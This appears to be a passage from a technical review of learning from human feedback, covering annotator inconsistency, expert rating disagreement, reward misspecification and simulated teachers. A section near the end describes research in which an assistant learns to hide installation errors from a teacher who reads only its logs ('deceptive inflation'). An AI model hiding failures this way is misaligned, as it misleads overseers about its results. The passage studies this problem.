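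Choices that depend on wording or order are more harmful because, as with flattery, collecting more of them doesn't help. If someone picks the first answer 75% of the time and A always comes first, their choices look exactly like a weak preference for A. Showing the answers in random order fixes this. Wording is harder to correct for because it is part of the text that the reward model scores, so the model may learn that one technical term sounds more dangerous than another.

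### Tests that can tell them apart

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the annotation task:

| Test | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | The answer changes | Non-attitude |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | The answer changes | Constructed preference |
| Reverse the order of two answers | The choice follows the position | Hasty or careless judgement |

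A genuine preference should pass all three, though people may waver when the options are close. High ratings for obvious failures, such as the answer that repeated the question, point to an artefact.

The tests overlap more than the table suggests. Someone who answers at random will fail all of them, so a failed rewording test points to a constructed preference only if the person gives the same answer when the wording is unchanged. Even this rule isn't reliable. The answer about Kanye West was an exact repeat, and the researchers called it a constructed preference because of its content. A changed answer can also indicate learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people relabelled the same texts after more practice at recognising persuasion techniques. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the researchers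 point out that perfect agreement would have ruled out any improvement.

Repeating items once also can't separate weak preferences from non-attitudes. Leaving ties aside, the 68% agreement in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if everyone picked their favourite 80% of the time on each occasion, or if people had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. People were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%), as the weak-preference explanation predicts, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

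For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a $5,000 project, repeating 5% would add about $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is too few to identify weak preferences. Someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time will match their earlier choice on 62.5% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Reliably telling these two people apart would take roughly 100 repeats. An "unsure" option would be a cheaper way to find some non-attitudes.

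### When consistent people mean different things

Consistency checks don't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can still answer consistently and pass every test in the table. Psychologists say that measurement invariance fails when a question measures different things for different people.

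Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found a likely example among experts. Three psychiatrists used five-point scales to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing the scales, but their agreement still ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 on the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

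The psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. In interviews, A said they always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the user to seek help, and C emphasised the user's cultural background.

They disagreed most about whether the chatbot made its limits clear. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and so rated 92% of responses 2 out of 5. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

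Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this quality, below the zero expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues say that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But since C gave nearly every response the same score, the negative value probably reflects a difference in strictness more than opposite rankings. If the psychiatrists compared pairs of responses instead of rating them separately, a constant difference in strictness would cancel out, but their different ideas of what makes a good response would remain.

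Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. Repeating items would make that possible, but finding out what each person meant by a score takes interviews or a statistical method called differential item functioning. This method checks whether people from different groups who give similar ratings overall respond differently to a particular item. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating and keeping the ratings for each approach separate.

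## What the methods share and what feedback cannot reveal

The interviews with the three psychiatrists revealed what each of them meant by a score, which their scores alone could not. The other cases also depend on information or assumptions from outside the feedback, as the table shows.

| Hidden property (case) | How a learner can represent it | Fixed or estimated | What can reveal it | If the assumption is wrong |
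|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (TAMER) | A probability for each possible delay | Fixed | Responses to events whose timing is known | Praise goes to the wrong action |
| Mistakes (Advise) | The probability that a label is right | Fixed, but estimated in later versions | The game's own reward, or several people labelling the same items | The learner trusts bad labels or ignores good ones |
| Meaning of silence (SABL) | The chance of silence after right and wrong actions | Fixed in SABL, estimated in I-SABL | Explicit feedback from the same teacher in the same situations | The learner may never find the right behaviour |
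| Dependence on the learner's habits (COACH) | Feedback as an estimate of the advantage | Fixed | Ratings of one step after different histories | The learner can settle on a worse route |
| Standard of comparison (regret model) | The reward given up compared with the best decisions | Fixed | Choices in a task with known rewards | The learner may circle forever or stop too early |
| Strength of preference (response times) | The speed at which evidence builds up | Estimated, usually assuming equal caution | Decision times without reading or interruptions | Careless clicks look like strong preferences |
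| Different wants (distributional preference learning) | A spread of scores for each answer | Estimated | Repeated answers from identified people | Random choices look like opposing tastes |
| Shared taste for flattery (GPT-4o) | A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, proposed later | Calculated where someone knows the truth | Independent checks of the facts | Training amplifies the flattery |
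| No settled preference (PRISM and PluriHarms) | A category for each response | Judged from inconsistent answers | Repeated, reworded and reordered questions | Arbitrary numbers become scores |

The methods that estimate a hidden property hold something else fixed. I-SABL, for example, learns what silence means but takes the error rate as given.

### One behaviour, several explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why a learner can't avoid assumptions of this kind. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed actions, so the actions alone can't reveal what the person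 wants. Giving feedback is also behaviour, so the same problem arises with labels and ratings.

Suppose a teacher compares answers A and B many times and always picks A. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How the teacher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the better answer |
| Perverse | 0 | 1 | Picks the worse answer |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks A regardless of value |

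All three predict every choice perfectly, so more comparisons won't help distinguish them, and neither will occasional mistakes by the teacher. If the teacher picks A 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model fits equally well with β = 1 and A ahead by 1, or with β = −1 and B ahead by 1. Developers rule out the second fit by requiring β to be positive, but nothing in the choices justifies this.

Suppose a learner knows that one of two answers is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.5 on average whichever answer is better, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general theorem of this kind to show that a learner that does not know the reward can always lose at least half as much as the greatest possible loss.

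Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, would not single out the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The perverse explanation adds only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so it is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent explanation is close to the simplest possible, because every explanation must reproduce the behaviour and this one contains almost nothing else.

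A realistic account of a person would also have to specify their biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic account longer than the degenerate ones, but they did not prove this. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

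People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. The researchers conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as rational, called normative assumptions. A learner needs such assumptions too, as three of the cases illustrate.

Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise to several teachers and used the game's reward to tell reliable teachers from unreliable ones. This assumes that the game's designers rewarded the right thing.

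SABL assumes that teachers judge correctly more often than not, so it sets the error rate below one half. Without this limit, feedback can be ambiguous. In a version of the rat game with only two directions, for example, swapping the correct direction and changing the error rate from 5% to 95% leaves the probability of every praise, punishment and silence unchanged.

Ratings can't establish whether a preference for flattery is a mistake. Someone who values being agreed with may give the same ratings as someone who is misled by agreement. Treating the preference as a bias may be well founded, but it requires a standard from outside the ratings, such as a fact the user has got wrong or the forum's verdict on a dispute.

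### How much a wrong model costs

Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any kind of person, however strange, but in practice a designer's model of people may be nearly right. Researchers have studied the effect of small errors in such a model mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward function from people's own behaviour.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a learner with a nearly perfect model of a person can still infer a very wrong reward. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden value θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval.

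Suppose the window is a trillionth wide and surrounds 0.9, and the person picks 0.9. The learner infers that θ is high, although the value that best explains this choice is below 0.001. The model is still almost perfect by ordinary standards, because even a person with such a low θ would pick a number in the window less than once in 1,000 tries.

The failure depends on the person having a quirk exactly where the data fall, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. They also proved a more encouraging result for cases where the probability of each action responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. The technical condition is strong log-concavity, and it gives

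average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real action probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. A more accurate model therefore gives a tighter bound, but the divergence must be four times smaller to halve the bound on the typical error.

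Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated chance, and then with data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and used it to stand in for them. As the learner's model of the human moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. This is reassuring, but the learner had only one unknown number to infer, and its final model was an exact copy of that policy.

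In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. They found that a wrong β is harmless when people are noisily rational, because it only rescales the reward. If the learner only needs to find the best policy, it is enough that people choose the best action more often than any other. By contrast, a learner that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

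An error in the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is more serious. Suppose a person can give up 979 points now to receive 1,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.98, the trade is worth 980 − 979 = 1, so at β = 1 the person accepts it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes 0.99 could explain the same choices by inferring that the person gives up 989 points. If someone later corrected the discount factor to 0.98 but kept the inferred reward, the trade would appear to lose 9 points.

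*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor or about the effects of actions can produce a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate also criticised how Hong and colleagues measured error, because rewards can be numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour, as with +0.01 and −0.01 for reaching a goal. Their own measure compares how rewards rank policies and ignores the rewards' overall size.

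Their results describe the worst case over nearly all possible reward functions, so they don't show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards may remove some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still a candidate.

The type of bias can matter more than its size. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which people's biases did far less harm when the learner knew about them than when it assumed noisy rationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a distant one. A learner that assumes the person can see both concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

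Designers can also estimate β instead of assuming it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from a set of options. A rating, for example, is a choice of number on a scale. This gives all six a common form, but people may choose more reliably when giving some kinds of feedback than others.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a way to estimate β for each kind of feedback. Researchers give people a known goal, ask them for feedback as if the goal were their own, and find the β that best explains their answers. In simulations with only five responses about an unknown goal, the fitted value worked much better than the usual β = 1 when the simulated people made many mistakes. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, which assumes unlimited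 data.

With so little data, overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. If someone picks an option that is worse by 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10. At the higher value, one mistaken choice can make the learner almost rule out the true reward. Griffith and colleagues recommended erring on the high side for Advise, but their learner received many more labels and could also learn from the game's reward.

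A small test with seven people supported fitting β. The participants found it hard to demonstrate a route on a slippery grid but easy to compare two routes. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback helped the learner use the demonstrations and choose which kind to request. In the simulations, however, fitting β did not help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no value of β describes that bias well. Calibration also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

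### Teachers who see only part of what happened

A teacher can judge carefully and still reward bad behaviour if they don't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the teacher reads a log of its work. The assistant can run the installation normally or add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose the installation works half the time and success is worth 4. A visible failure is worth −2, and a hidden one is worth −3 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Hidden failures and skipped installations both leave an empty log, and the teacher thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log is the result of a hidden failure. The teacher therefore values an empty log at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3.

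| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.3 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |

Standard RLHF would train the assistant to hide errors, even though showing them is better. To prevent this, the teacher would have to believe that more than two-thirds of empty logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation, because it makes the teacher overestimate the policy's results.

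They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant performs worse so that the teacher won't underestimate it. For example, it might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked. Suppose what happened fully determines what the teacher sees. Then a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best.

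Even a learner that knows exactly what the teacher saw and believed may not be able to correct fully for the teacher's limited view. In the example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant hid errors. If the teacher thinks both are equally likely, their feedback shows only that the two kinds of success have an average value of 4. Both could be worth 4, or either kind could be worth 8 and the other 0.

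The teacher's choices would be the same in every case, however many comparisons they made. If the learner happened to settle on the last possibility, it would hide errors again. In general, feedback can't distinguish two sets of values if, for everything the teacher might see, both have the same average under the teacher's beliefs. Adding the same constant to every value wouldn't change the teacher's choices either.

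Sometimes no such ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues ran four simulated tests in which one learner knew the teacher's exact beliefs. That learner found the best policy in three tests, while the standard learner found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about the teacher's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. For harder cases, they suggest showing some teachers everything, which takes more resources, or letting teachers question the system about what it did.

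### Simulated teachers and real ones

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated teachers that behave as the learner's model assumes, as in the tests by Yamagata and colleagues and many of the tests that use response times. Such tests can't show whether real people behave that way. ResponseRank, for example, improved predictions in simulations but not with real annotators' response times.

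*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviews 18 papers on robots and other agents that learn from feedback, including those on TAMER, Advise, SABL and COACH. Thirteen used simulated teachers, and three of these involved no people. Most of the simulated teachers responded immediately and without error. Eleven papers acknowledged that real people behave differently.

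The researchers proposed making simulated teachers more realistic by varying five attributes:

- **Frequency** is the share of actions that get feedback.
- **Delay** is the time from the start of an action to the response.
- **Strictness** is how good an action must be to earn praise.
- **Bias** is a tendency to give positive or negative feedback.
- **Accuracy** is how often the feedback matches that of a perfect teacher.

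The tests used a learner that combined TAMER with the game's own reward and had to pick up and drop off a passenger in a small grid world. Less frequent, slower or less accurate feedback slowed its learning. Leniency was more harmful, and the learner could not learn the task from the most lenient teachers, probably because a lenient teacher gives the best action and a mediocre one the same praise. Bias mattered little in the long run unless the teacher gave only positive feedback.

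Huang and colleagues then had people press buttons to give positive or negative feedback to a robot arm that was trying to place a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. Of the 22 people whose data they analysed, about half gave no feedback on some actions, and nearly all were slightly biased towards praise. Most were also more lenient than the perfect teacher.

Afterwards, the participants adjusted sliders to make a simulated teacher behave as they thought they had. Their settings for bias correlated with their actual bias (0.63), but those for delay, strictness and accuracy did not correlate significantly with their behaviour. Seven people set their delay to a hundredth of a second or less. So asking people to describe their own habits isn't a reliable way to set these values. The drivers in the study by Zhu and colleagues gave useful reports of their delays, but they rated specific events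 on a four-point scale.

For preference comparisons, the *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers with various faults, because testing every method on real people would take too long. According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022), some of these simulated teachers make mistakes, some skip pairs that are very similar or very different, and some give too much weight to what they saw last.

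Lindner and El-Assady welcomed the benchmark but objected that its simulated faults were not based on human data or research on cognitive biases. They argue that a realistic model must allow for differences between people and settings, and for changes during training. A method that copes with the simulated faults has passed a harder test than one tested only with perfect teachers, but it may still fail with people.

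### Several hidden properties at once

Real teachers can be late, lenient and inconsistent at the same time, and one of these properties can look like another. Suppose 80% of a robot's actions are good, in no particular order, and a teacher judges every action correctly but one step late. If the learner ignores the delay, only 68% of the labels will be correct for the actions they arrive with (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and it may estimate that the teacher is wrong 32% of the time.

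This conclusion is wrong because the teacher never makes a mistake and the labels contain no information about the actions they arrive with. The labels match those actions 68% of the time only because most actions are good and most labels are praise. Designers who know which actions were good can compare each label with the previous action and find that every label matches. A learner without that knowledge could keep adjusting its estimate of the error rate and never detect the delay.

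Even the five attributes overlap. Huang and colleagues count missing feedback as incorrect when they calculate accuracy, so a teacher who responds to 60% of actions, always correctly, scores 60%. They measure bias by comparing the share of actions that received praise with the share that were optimal, so a teacher who praises good but imperfect actions will appear both lenient and positively biased.

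In the simulated game, the researchers varied one attribute at a time. They expect several departures from perfect feedback to do more harm together than separately, but did not test this. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. For example, a delay matters less if the robot repeats each action for several steps, because a late signal will often still apply to the same kind of action.

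Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With four levels of each attribute, researchers would test 20 settings if they varied one attribute at a time, but 1,024 if they combined them all. They could instead give each simulated teacher the full set of values measured from one real person. This would preserve any link between attributes, such as slow teachers also being lenient, and would avoid combinations that no real teacher shows. It still wouldn't capture how a teacher changes during a session. One participant in the robot-arm study tolerated failed catches at first, to let the robot explore, and became stricter as it improved.
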